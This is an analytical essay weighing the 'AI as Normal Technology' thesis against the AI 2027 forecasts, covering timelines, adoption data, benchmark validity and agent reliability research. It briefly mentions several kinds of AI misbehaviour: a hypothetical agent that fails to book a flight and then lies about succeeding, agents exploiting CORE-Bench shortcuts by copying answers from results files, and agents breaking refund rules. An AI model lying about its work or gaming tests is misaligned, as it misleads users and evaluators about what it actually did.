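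They also gave a much humbler example. None of the six would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not book a flight to London by mistake. An AI agent might get lost in the website, fail to make the booking, and then lie about having succeeded. The difficulty is the many kinds of rare error, which a good average score can hide. The AI 2027 authors expected developers to fix such flaws within 10 years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer. Saying that they would not be very surprised by failure is a weak prediction, because success would not contradict it.

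The remaining points were mostly about policy. The six agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and that a secret burst of AI improvement would be dangerous. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment. They differed on how much this matters, because AI 2027 expects other forms of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not.

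### Whether a laboratory can build strong AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that strong AGI could not arrive suddenly. If they are right, their concession about it does little to weaken their position. In the joint statement, they called AGI a property of a system and its environment together. They argued that a company could not produce it in a laboratory by making language models larger, because the system would have to learn through use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could improve. They thought their framework might still be useful if strong AGI came gradually in this way.

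The AI 2027 authors see current models as early signs of strong AGI. They expect strong AGI to emerge from the lab once AI fully automates AI research, and in November 2025 they thought this would more likely than not happen within 10 years.

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing knowledge of a particular workplace with the general ability to learn. AI does have to learn about a particular workplace there, because no laboratory can supply all of that knowledge in advance. But the joint definition of strong AGI requires the ability to learn and adapt as well as the best people do, which a brilliant new employee has before knowing anything about the firm. Narayanan and Kapoor can rule out strong AGI in the laboratory only if AI cannot acquire this general ability without long experience of real work. Their examples, such as self-driving cars, show that systems that were poor at learning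 on the job needed many years of real-world experience, but not that developers cannot improve the ability to learn by other means.

AI 2027 also has a gap in its argument. Automated researchers can most easily improve what they can measure in a laboratory. If the skills that make a good employee are hard to test without real customers and real consequences, a laboratory could produce AI that is superb at coding and mathematics but still falls short of strong AGI.

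### The forecasters' changing dates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe 2027 as their most likely year for strong AGI at the time of publication, with medians somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because strong AGI might take decades longer than expected but could hardly arrive much sooner. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

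The forecasters have since moved their dates in both directions and changed what they forecast. In 2026 they focused on an earlier milestone, the automated coder. They define it as AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Third forecaster's median |
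|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Larsen: 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Larsen: 2033 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead: January 2029 |

FutureSearch, whose forecasters had worked on the same question and were more conservative, said that the AI 2027 authors moved gradually towards its position during 2025 and then moved sharply back. In the joint statement, the AI 2027 authors attributed the gradual move to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the move back mainly to faster progress in coding agents. Kokotajlo also lowered the standard he thought an automated coder would have to meet,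 because a new Claude model had impressed him. He had required an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person three years, and he now required the same rate on tasks that would take one year.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, though the predicted merger of China's AI companies into one national effort had not happened.

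Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain a simple version of their August method. They start with how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, subtract one to get the gain, and assume the gain doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed was 2 times, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed of 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall forecast was earlier, partly because the full model lets the doubling speed up.

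The forecast date depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which nobody knows well. One study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which its researchers thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4 times. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting speed-up of 1.2 gives a date in the spring of 2029, and a starting speed-up of 4 gives one in the autumn of 2027. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and another 10 percent that it would arrive after October 2070.

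In the latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to strong AGI, would exist before 2028.

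Their main reason was a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. From it they calculated that AI was already making the company's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this at under 4 percent. Their different methods still gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, METR had published a curve to support its estimate that test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Outsiders had much less evidence for its guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and the 1.7 figure depends on that guess.

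The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also takes the risk of superintelligence seriously, thought the forecasters had moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm what the companies had been saying for months.

The AI 2027 forecasters were right to revise their forecasts publicly, in both directions, as the evidence changed. But medians that move by years within months are a poor guide to any particular year. The causal argument doesn't depend on the exact year, because if AI can automate its own improvement, it matters much less whether that happens in 2027 or 2032. The revision also shows that the joint statement was vague, since it gave no number for how much partly automated research could speed up before the change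 counted as dramatic.

### Whether AI can do everything people do

The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can come to do everything a human can do, but better. The blogger then offers what the post calls a little proof by induction. If AI can do everything better than people, and whoever does a job better ends up doing it, then AI takes all the existing jobs. It also takes any new jobs it creates, and so on without end.

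theahura thinks the burden of proof has moved to those who say that AI cannot do some particular thing. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings. Managing other AI systems is a task like any other, so the work of supervision that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep would go too. Some customers will always want things made by humans, but theahura compares this to the trade in hand-carved souvenirs.

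The argument is useful because it leaves out many irrelevant questions, such as whether AI is conscious. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted most of its conclusion in the joint statement. They disagree with theahura about whether AI will get there and how fast, and the proof assumes that it will and gives no dates. Recordings may also fail to capture the rare errors and unwritten knowledge that make many jobs hard to automate.

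The premise that the better worker always gets the job is also doubtful. A law can require a person to make certain decisions. Computing power may also be scarce enough that a company uses its AI where it earns the most and pays people to do other work, even if the AI could do that work better. The amount of such work and its wages would depend on how cheap AI became.

Chess offers some support for theahura's view of supervision. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then the programs improved until the human partner added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that few jobs resemble chess, and managing a hospital ward or a lawsuit does involve more than calculation. But for a while, human partners in chess also seemed to supply something the programs lacked.

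## How fast people and firms are taking up AI

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI 2027 authors about how fast AI is spreading now, as well as about its future. In August 2024, researchers found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. In a World Bank conference slide titled "Adoption happens at human speed", Narayanan contrasted that figure with the share of working hours in which people were using AI, which was only 0.5 to 3.5 percent. Scott Alexander discussed the same study in his essay for the AI Futures Project and still thought AI appeared to be spreading faster than any earlier technology.

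Both read the study correctly, but Alexander was counting the people who use AI and Narayanan the hours they spend using it. A technology can reach many people long before it takes up much of their time.

### Five measures of uptake

Claims about adoption usually rest on one of five measures. Access is the number of people who could use a capability. Any use is the number who use it at all. Frequency and intensity cover how often people use it, for how long and for what. Changed workflows are jobs people have reorganised because of the tool. Measured output is how much an economy or a firm produces for the hours its people work.

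The uptake of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, looks different depending on whether the measure is access, use, workflows or output. In the table below, the figures on access and use come from Narayanan and Kapoor. The figure on workflows comes from *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analysed more than half a million messages that academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The judgement on output comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) and covers all AI products together.

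| Measure | ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Access | OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability almost instantly |
| Any use | 100 million users about two months after release |
| Frequency and intensity | Under 1 percent of users used "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after those models came out |
| Changed workflows | Scientists mostly use it for reading and writing, which they did before |
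| Measured output | No large effect on GDP so far |

OpenAI can expand access to its models with one update, but changing workflows depends on millions of employees and their managers. An employee who asks ChatGPT to polish one email a month counts fully as a user. Even an employee who saves an hour on every report may not increase the firm's output if each report then waits a week for approval.

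### The authors' case against rapid adoption

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they completely disagreed with the idea that people were adopting AI at unprecedented speed. They thought most of the evidence for it came from confusing deployment with diffusion.

They mainly criticized a widely shared chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than other well-known apps. They thought the comparison was unfair because Instagram, Facebook and Twitter grow slowly at first, being of little use until a person's friends join, whereas ChatGPT was useful from the first day. Spotify initially admitted people by invitation only, and Netflix started with a limited catalogue and charged a subscription. The chart also left out Pokémon Go and Threads, which grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster, though Threads later proved something of a disappointment.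 A year after reaching 100 million users, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million, so its growth must have slowed sharply once curious people had tried it.

These are good reasons to ignore the chart, and two months is too short for people to change how they work. But the slowdown was also poor evidence of what would follow. More than a billion people use AI in 2026, although that number includes users of many products besides ChatGPT.

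Narayanan and Kapoor noted that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, ChatGPT's name for reasoning models, less than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. The figure supported their thesis, but they are enthusiastic users of AI themselves and called it "frankly pretty depressing."

That figure seems to describe only people who used ChatGPT for free. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of free users who used reasoning models on a given day had risen from under 1 percent before GPT-5 to 7 percent within days of its release. Among Plus subscribers, the share had risen from 7 percent to 24 percent. Users previously had to pick a reasoning model from a menu, but GPT-5 began to choose for them.

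Narayanan and Kapoor cite this jump as an example of AI companies shifting attention from models to products. It fits their scheme, in which product design is a separate stage. But it also means that use was low partly because the menu was confusing, which OpenAI could fix much faster than people change their habits. Other low figures for AI use may have similarly simple causes.

Narayanan and Kapoor at first put the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast down to a cognitive bias, which always makes the current change seem bigger than those people have already got used to. In September 2025 they wrote that they "were wrong", because the instant release of new capabilities gave the feeling a real cause. Their view of how fast people were adopting AI changed little.

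Narayanan and Kapoor also promised an in-depth analysis of the speed of diffusion, but they do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. When Kapoor and colleagues announced their new laboratory in November, they still listed the pace of AI diffusion among the topics society needs evidence on. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that several popular statistics prove little, but they have not offered their own estimate.

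### Professional use and revenue

Alexander based his case on how many people already use AI in skilled work. He cited a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. In a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 62 percent already used AI to help write code, and another 14 percent planned to start soon. In a survey of government employees, 51 percent used AI daily or several times a week. He wrote that these numbers were the lowest they would ever be.

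The government survey is the most useful of these because it asked how often people used AI. Figures for whether people have used AI at all can vary greatly with the question. For example, Alexander cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cited one in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

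Alexander also rejected working hours as a measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, he wrote, yet few would call Amazon unimportant. He mentioned press reports that the White House might have used a chatbot to set its tariffs on other countries in April 2025. The government denied this, but if the reports were true, a single chatbot session could have affected world trade.

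He is right that brief use can have large effects. But Amazon took decades to change retailing, by building warehouses and delivery networks and driving other shops out of business. His example therefore also fits the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect most of the effects to come from adaptation.

Alexander noted that employees often use AI against company policy, so surveys of workers may reveal little about their firms' decisions. Firms that adopt AI often need help. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly to farmers, to set up tools that give, for example, personalised advice on applying pesticide. In the keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that many companies had rushed to automate business processes with agents and were now discovering the limits, costs and even legal liabilities.

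Revenue is the strongest evidence of rapid uptake. It is a better measure than the number of users because people who are merely curious can usually try a chatbot for free. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd found that it had already reached $100 billion by July. Even the AI 2027 scenario underestimated revenue. Its largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

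Such growth is hard to explain unless many customers find AI worth paying for. But revenue measures what customers spend, and their own output may have risen by much more than that or hardly at all. Some of the money pays for experiments that firms will later abandon. The total is also small for a general-purpose technology. Even if every customer were American, $100 billion would be only about a third of one percent of American GDP.

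Todd's review of forecasts helps Narayanan and Kapoor's case because forecasters made their largest errors about capabilities and were closer on use at work. Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 percent by September. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7 percent. Todd and most others also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

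The errors shrank as the forecasts moved from laboratory results towards economic effects, as believers in slow diffusion would expect. But the same pattern would appear if the economy lagged behind the laboratory by three years instead of thirty, so it is evidence that there is a delay but little evidence of how long it is.

### What workers report in 2026

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* uses repeated, nationally representative surveys in the United States. In August 2026, 60.8 percent of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for some purpose, and 40.5 percent of employed people used it for work. They used it during 5.3 percent of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.1 percent of those hours.

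For a 40-hour week, this comes to about two hours of use and 50 minutes saved, averaged over all workers. Most workers don't use AI at work. Those who do spend about five hours a week using it and save about two hours, assuming they work typical hours.

Both sides can again find support in these numbers. The share of adults using AI has grown by half since August 2024. The share of working hours that involve generative AI has grown at least as much, to 5.3 percent, which is 1.5 times the top of the 2024 range and about ten times the bottom. But almost 95 percent of working hours still involve no generative AI, nearly four years after ChatGPT came out.

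Growth may also have stalled recently. Todd puts AI use at 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the tracker shows 5.3 percent of working hours in August 2026. Tasks and hours are slightly different measures, but the figures give little sign that workers used AI more intensively in a year when AI companies' revenue soared.

Agents may explain part of this. A programmer who leaves an agent running all afternoon adds a few minutes to the time people spend using AI, but may add a great deal to the bill. Hours of use were a reasonable measure of intensity when people mostly typed questions to chatbots. As agents do longer tasks alone, surveys of how long workers use AI will miss more of what it does, and an economy could come to depend heavily on AI while reported hours of use hardly change.

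Generative AI has reached more workers than the personal computer had at the same age. According to Harvard University, it reached about 44 percent adoption at work, a level similar to the PC's, in a third of the time. That is higher than the 40.5 percent for August, so the comparison presumably uses another date or definition. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay discussed an earlier comparison, which found that 40 percent of adults had adopted generative AI within two years, while 20 percent had adopted the PC within three.

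"AI as Normal Technology" objected that comparing chatbot adoption with PC adoption ignored how many hours people used each, and that a PC was expensive while access to a chatbot costs little. Many early internet users also had to buy a computer before they could go online, and then found few websites to visit.

The objection about price explains AI's faster spread but doesn't disprove it. AI reaches people through computers, phones and networks they already have, and this advantage will last. The objection about hours is more serious, because an office worker with an early PC may have used it for much of the day. PCs could therefore have had fewer users than AI but more hours of use.

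Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". American workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them, fewer than half of the workers use it. Exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job AI could help with, explain only some of the differences in use between occupations and tasks.

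People who do very similar work and could use the same tools often make different choices about using them. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if habits and learning set the pace of adoption. But Narayanan also suggested in his keynote that people who have had little success with AI may know something about its practical limits that the AI industry does not. If he is right, many of them might adopt AI quickly once models improve, which would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that capability matters little to diffusion.

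Vinsel (2026), a scholar of technology studies, explains the uneven uptake historically in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*. Drawing on sociologists such as Everett Rogers, Vinsel treats adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people learn. Hype gets people to experiment. A few influential early adopters show what a tool can do, and others try it and keep it only if it helps them. Most people wait until its usefulness is obvious and, where cost matters, until the price has fallen. When managers force a tool on their staff, Vinsel regards the managers as the adopters.

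Vinsel calls the uptake of generative AI so far "totally normal, and boring even". His account fits what Bick and colleagues found, because workers in the same job would use AI to very different degrees if many were still learning how. But Vinsel describes the steps people go through without saying how long they take. When a tool is free and takes a minute to try, people can learn from one another much faster than they could with a machine that cost a month's wages. Adoption can therefore be normal in Vinsel's sense even if it is three times as fast as it was for the PC.

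### Where scientists' saved hours go

Scientists use AI more than most other workers do. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied how scientists spend the time it saves them. The group, most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, combined about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the researchers surveyed used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

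Yet nearly half of the researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). They also spent substantial time checking AI output. AI had sped up analysis, coding and writing, so physical experiments and validation now held up more of the work. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do very well.

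Suppose a project takes 12 months, with four months of analysis and writing and eight months of experiments. If AI makes the analysis and writing twice as fast, the project takes 10 months, which is only a sixth less. Even if AI did that part instantly, the experiments would still take eight months.

This is the kind of limit Narayanan and Kapoor described when they wrote that AI often speeds up parts of the work that were never the bottleneck. In their view, earlier technologies have already made most of the available savings in those parts, and regulation or other outside constraints protect the rest. But a longer backlog could also be a good sign. A laboratory with time to test 10 hypotheses can choose better ones from 50 plausible candidates than from 12, so it may learn more from each experiment. However, Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists reported a shift towards safer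 questions, which would reduce this benefit.

Scientists' requests to AI also suggest that most have not yet reorganised their work around it. Liao and colleagues, all of whom work at or for OpenAI, studied 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. When looking for research directions, scientists often asked AI to suggest what to investigate, but when developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked AI to refine or judge it. They followed up on AI's work after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

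Bick and colleagues found that chat records like these tend to make work look more generic than it is, because many occupations share activities such as writing. The large share of reading and writing may therefore hide more specialised uses.

In the same study, 98 percent of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Scientists who had signed up for the special plan were probably keener on AI than most. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a survey of researchers worldwide in which the share using AI tools rose from 37 percent in 2024 to 58 percent in 2025. Only 27 percent thought they had adequate training, and only 22 percent of the Americans thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

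The optimism and the doubt are compatible, because AI could help scientists publish more without making any single study better. Aiken et al. argue that science rewards speed and volume, which makes AI attractive regardless of its effect on rigour. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly described research and legal services in 2025 as arms races in which everyone becomes more productive but society gains little. In such fields, AI might change workflows and save a lot of time without leading to more useful output.

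### Output

The effects on the wider economy are still small. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life". Lambert thinks most people have received no tangible new goods from it and that society resists change more than it did in earlier technological revolutions. In Lambert's view, the AI revolution is less than five years old and could take a century.

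The lack of a visible effect on GDP is weak evidence for slow diffusion, because an effect of the expected size would be hard to see. In Harvard's tracker, the time workers save with AI equals 2.1 percent of work hours. If they used all of that time for extra work, output per hour would rise by about 2 percent. Spread over the years since ChatGPT's release, that is roughly half a percentage point a year, and productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons.

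Narayanan used a more cautious estimate in his World Bank slides. Its figures imply that productivity rises by a quarter of the share of hours in which people use AI, so using AI in 5.3 percent of hours gives a total gain of about 1.3 percent. Neither calculation includes work that agents do unsupervised.

Employment is an even less direct measure. Narayanan said in his keynote that AI was almost as good as people at translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. He attributed this partly to demand, since there is almost no limit to how much people might want translated. If so, the amount of translated text may have multiplied while the number of translators stayed the same. Stable employment would then reflect new demand created by AI, and we could infer very little from it about how fast AI translation had spread.

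## What the gains in reasoning models showed

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that disappointment with GPT-5 should not persuade anyone of their thesis, because it concerns AI's effects on society rather than its capabilities. For the same reason, they wrote, a breakthrough the next day "shouldn't cause you to be more skeptical of our views". They also wondered how good a person's evidence could be if a single product update changed that person's mind about the future of AI. They considered GPT-5 a success because it made ChatGPT easier to use, and they blamed constant hype for the disappointment.

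Narayanan and Kapoor had also made narrower claims about AI systems themselves. They said that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is, that unreliability holds agents back, and that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. Better models could prove any of these claims wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor seemed to accept this. In the same article, they announced plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs benchmarks on AI agents, into an early warning system for agents that become capable enough to transform some field. They wrote that such agents would "much more acutely stress our theses" about barriers outside the technology.

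### What a benchmark score is worth

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI benchmarks are useful for tracking methods but lack construct validity for predicting economic effects. The easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble professional work. A program can check whether an AI system has sorted legal enquiries by area of law, because each enquiry has a right answer. Automating court filings would change the profession far more, but a program can't score a filing in the same way because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

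Forecasts have the same weakness. Metaculus needs questions with clear answers, so its question about when machines will match human intelligence depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95 percent chance that machines would meet this standard by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the definition was so watered down that the forecast revealed little about AI's effects.

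Narayanan and Kapoor compare benchmark designers to climbers who keep reaching false summits. Each time AI passes a test, people discover what the test left out and design another. Critics call this moving the goalposts, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is to be expected, because it is hard to design a test for abilities well beyond those of current systems. They think the only sure way to find out whether AI is useful at a job is to build the product and try it with professionals.

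Scores have since risen much faster than forecasters such as Todd expected, reaching 94 percent on FrontierMath by September 2026. AI systems also proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, so high scores in mathematics accompanied an ability that experts value. But mathematics is the most favourable case for a benchmark, because mathematicians want results that a computer can check. The FrontierMath scores are good evidence that benchmarks can measure a real ability, but they are poor evidence of how well AI can prepare court filings.

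METR, the evaluation organisation, also measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In early 2025, the best model it tested succeeded half of the time on tasks of about an hour. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a person a day or more. Task length is closer to real work than an exam score is, and harder to dismiss. But most of METR's tasks were software problems that a computer could score, and succeeding half of the time is a low standard for a worker. When METR required an 80% success rate, the task length for early 2025 fell to about 15 minutes.

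*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which Narayanan also worked on, examined what researchers can still learn from a benchmark once AI has nearly solved it. The study used CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent must rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results. When agents approached perfect scores, the researchers read their logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In some tasks, an agent could copy the answer from a results file already in the folder. Weaker agents had never got far enough to expose most of these flaws.

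The researchers then corrected the test. The best agent scored 100 percent on the new version, and the next four scored 97.4 percent. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, the top agents again came close to full marks. The flaws support what Narayanan and Kapoor had said about benchmarks. But fixing the flaws did not lower the scores, so agents really had learned to reproduce papers.

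Nadgir and colleagues also ran the kind of trial the original essay had called for, a small randomised experiment with 20 papers. People working with an agent took about half as long as people working alone. The true gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without an agent hit the three-hour limit. In this case, the practical benefit was consistent with the benchmark result.

Another of their results fits the distinction between models and products. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9 percent of the tasks inside OpenAI's Codex program but only 51.3 percent inside CORE-Agent. The software around the model, which developers call a scaffold, accounted for the difference of about 44 points. But a company can replace a scaffold much faster than a hospital can retrain its staff, so delays caused by scaffolds may be short.

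### Two agents with the same score

Narayanan described two kinds of agent with 70 percent accuracy. One always solves the same 70 percent of tasks, so a company can automate those tasks. The other has a 70 percent chance of solving any given task, so someone has to check everything it does.

Longer jobs widen the difference. If a job has five steps and the second agent's failures are independent, that agent has about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of completing all five. The first agent completes the job every time if the company chose a job made up of steps it can do. To finish nine out of ten such jobs, the second agent would have to succeed at almost 98 percent of individual steps.

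The second agent has an advantage when a computer can check each result quickly, because it can try again after a failure. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 percent, while the first agent never gets past 70 percent however often it tries. This may partly explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming, where proof checkers and automatic tests catch many failures. Trying again is much less attractive if a lawyer needs an hour to check each attempt.

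Real agents fall between these two. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 61 percent of retail customer-service tasks on a single attempt but only 25 percent on every one of eight attempts. An agent of the first kind would have stayed at 61 percent, and one of the second kind would have fallen to 2 percent.

### How reliable agents became

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tried to measure aspects of performance that accuracy doesn't capture. They divided reliability into four dimensions, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which failures can kill people.

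- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails, or a database returns its fields in a different order.
- **Predictability:** whether its confidence is a good guide to its success. Narayanan called this dimension calibration in his keynote. Strictly, an agent is calibrated if it succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks on which it is 80 percent confident. It should also be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which the researchers call discrimination.
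- **Safety:** how often an agent breaks the rules it works under, and how much harm it does when it breaks them. Narayanan called this operational safety.

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer requests such as refunds and booking changes. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

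Each agent attempted each task five times. The group also reworded every request in five ways, gave tools a 20 percent chance of failing, changed the data format, and asked agents afterwards how confident they were. It used another language model to check for broken rules.

In his keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that accuracy had shot up over about 24 months while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. According to Rabanser and colleagues, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer agents were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, and most agents handled tool failures well. But agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt, and many were still sensitive to the wording of instructions. On GAIA, some of the newest models had become worse at distinguishing their right answers from their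 wrong ones. On τ-bench, agents most often broke the rule requiring them to charge or refund the correct amount.

The small overall gain depends partly on how the group calculated it. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers left safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Consistency is the average of three scores, for results, steps and costs. Getting the same result each time, which the 70 percent example illustrates, therefore accounts for only a ninth of the total. Because steps count, an agent loses points for reaching the right answer by a different route. Most models were also already near the maximum on two of the three parts of robustness, so they had little room to improve on those.

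The score for consistent results can fall as an agent improves. For each task, the researchers take the share of attempts that succeed, *p*, and calculate (2*p* − 1)². The first agent in the example scores 1, because *p* is always either 0 or 1, and the second scores 0.16, although both have the same accuracy. But an agent that fails at everything also scores 1. If it improves until it solves every task half of the time, its score falls to 0, and if it then improves to nine times in ten, its score rises to only 0.64.

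A model can therefore lose consistency just because it has begun to solve tasks it could not solve before. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. The scoring formula may also contribute to this result. Five attempts per task are also too few for a precise score. The second agent would score 0.33 on average instead of 0.16, because it would sometimes succeed or fail all five times by luck. Readers had already found a mistake in how an earlier version of the paper calculated this part of the score.

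The group acknowledged that two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work and that it had used a single scaffold for each. It had not yet tested scaffolds that many programmers use, such as Claude Code and Codex. Since the choice of scaffold changed accuracy on CORE-Bench by about 44 points, it could well change reliability too.

A more basic objection is that agents will become reliable as they become more capable, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only near perfect accuracy, and that agents are still far from it on realistic tasks. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents several times each on CORE-Bench and found an average success rate of 93 percent. The more accurate agents were also more consistent. Five agents are a small sample, but the result suggests that consistency does improve with capability once accuracy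 is already high.

Although the same agents got only 7 percent of their results wrong, they were not predictable. They reported an average confidence of just 32.1 percent, and none did better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. A user who knew the error rate would still have had to check every result.

Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made simulated services fail up to 60 percent of the time. The models' chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but their chance of succeeding all three times dropped sharply. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model, succeeded all three times on 56.5 percent of tasks at the highest failure rate. *Beyond pass@1* found, across 23,392 runs, that reliability falls faster than proportionally as tasks become longer and more complex. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*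 (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the four dimensions for agents that act on the outside world or have a memory. It also warns that the ranking of agents can change depending on which tasks and which judge are used.

Reliability therefore seems to lag behind accuracy, though the size of the gap is uncertain. None of these studies shows that closing it will take decades. How much the gap matters also depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable working alone. They think coding assistants spread widely despite being unreliable because programmers review the output.

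### Forecasting

The most specific predictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay concern two tasks at which Narayanan and Kapoor think people already perform about as well as possible. One is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at this, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools.

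Narayanan and Kapoor reason that chance plays a large part in events like elections, so even an ideal forecaster would often be wrong. They call this irreducible error. In September 2025, they added that the limit on accuracy can move, since better polls make better forecasts possible. They think a well-trained team with fairly simple software can forecast almost as accurately as the available information allows, because forecasting, unlike chess, does not reward huge amounts of calculation.

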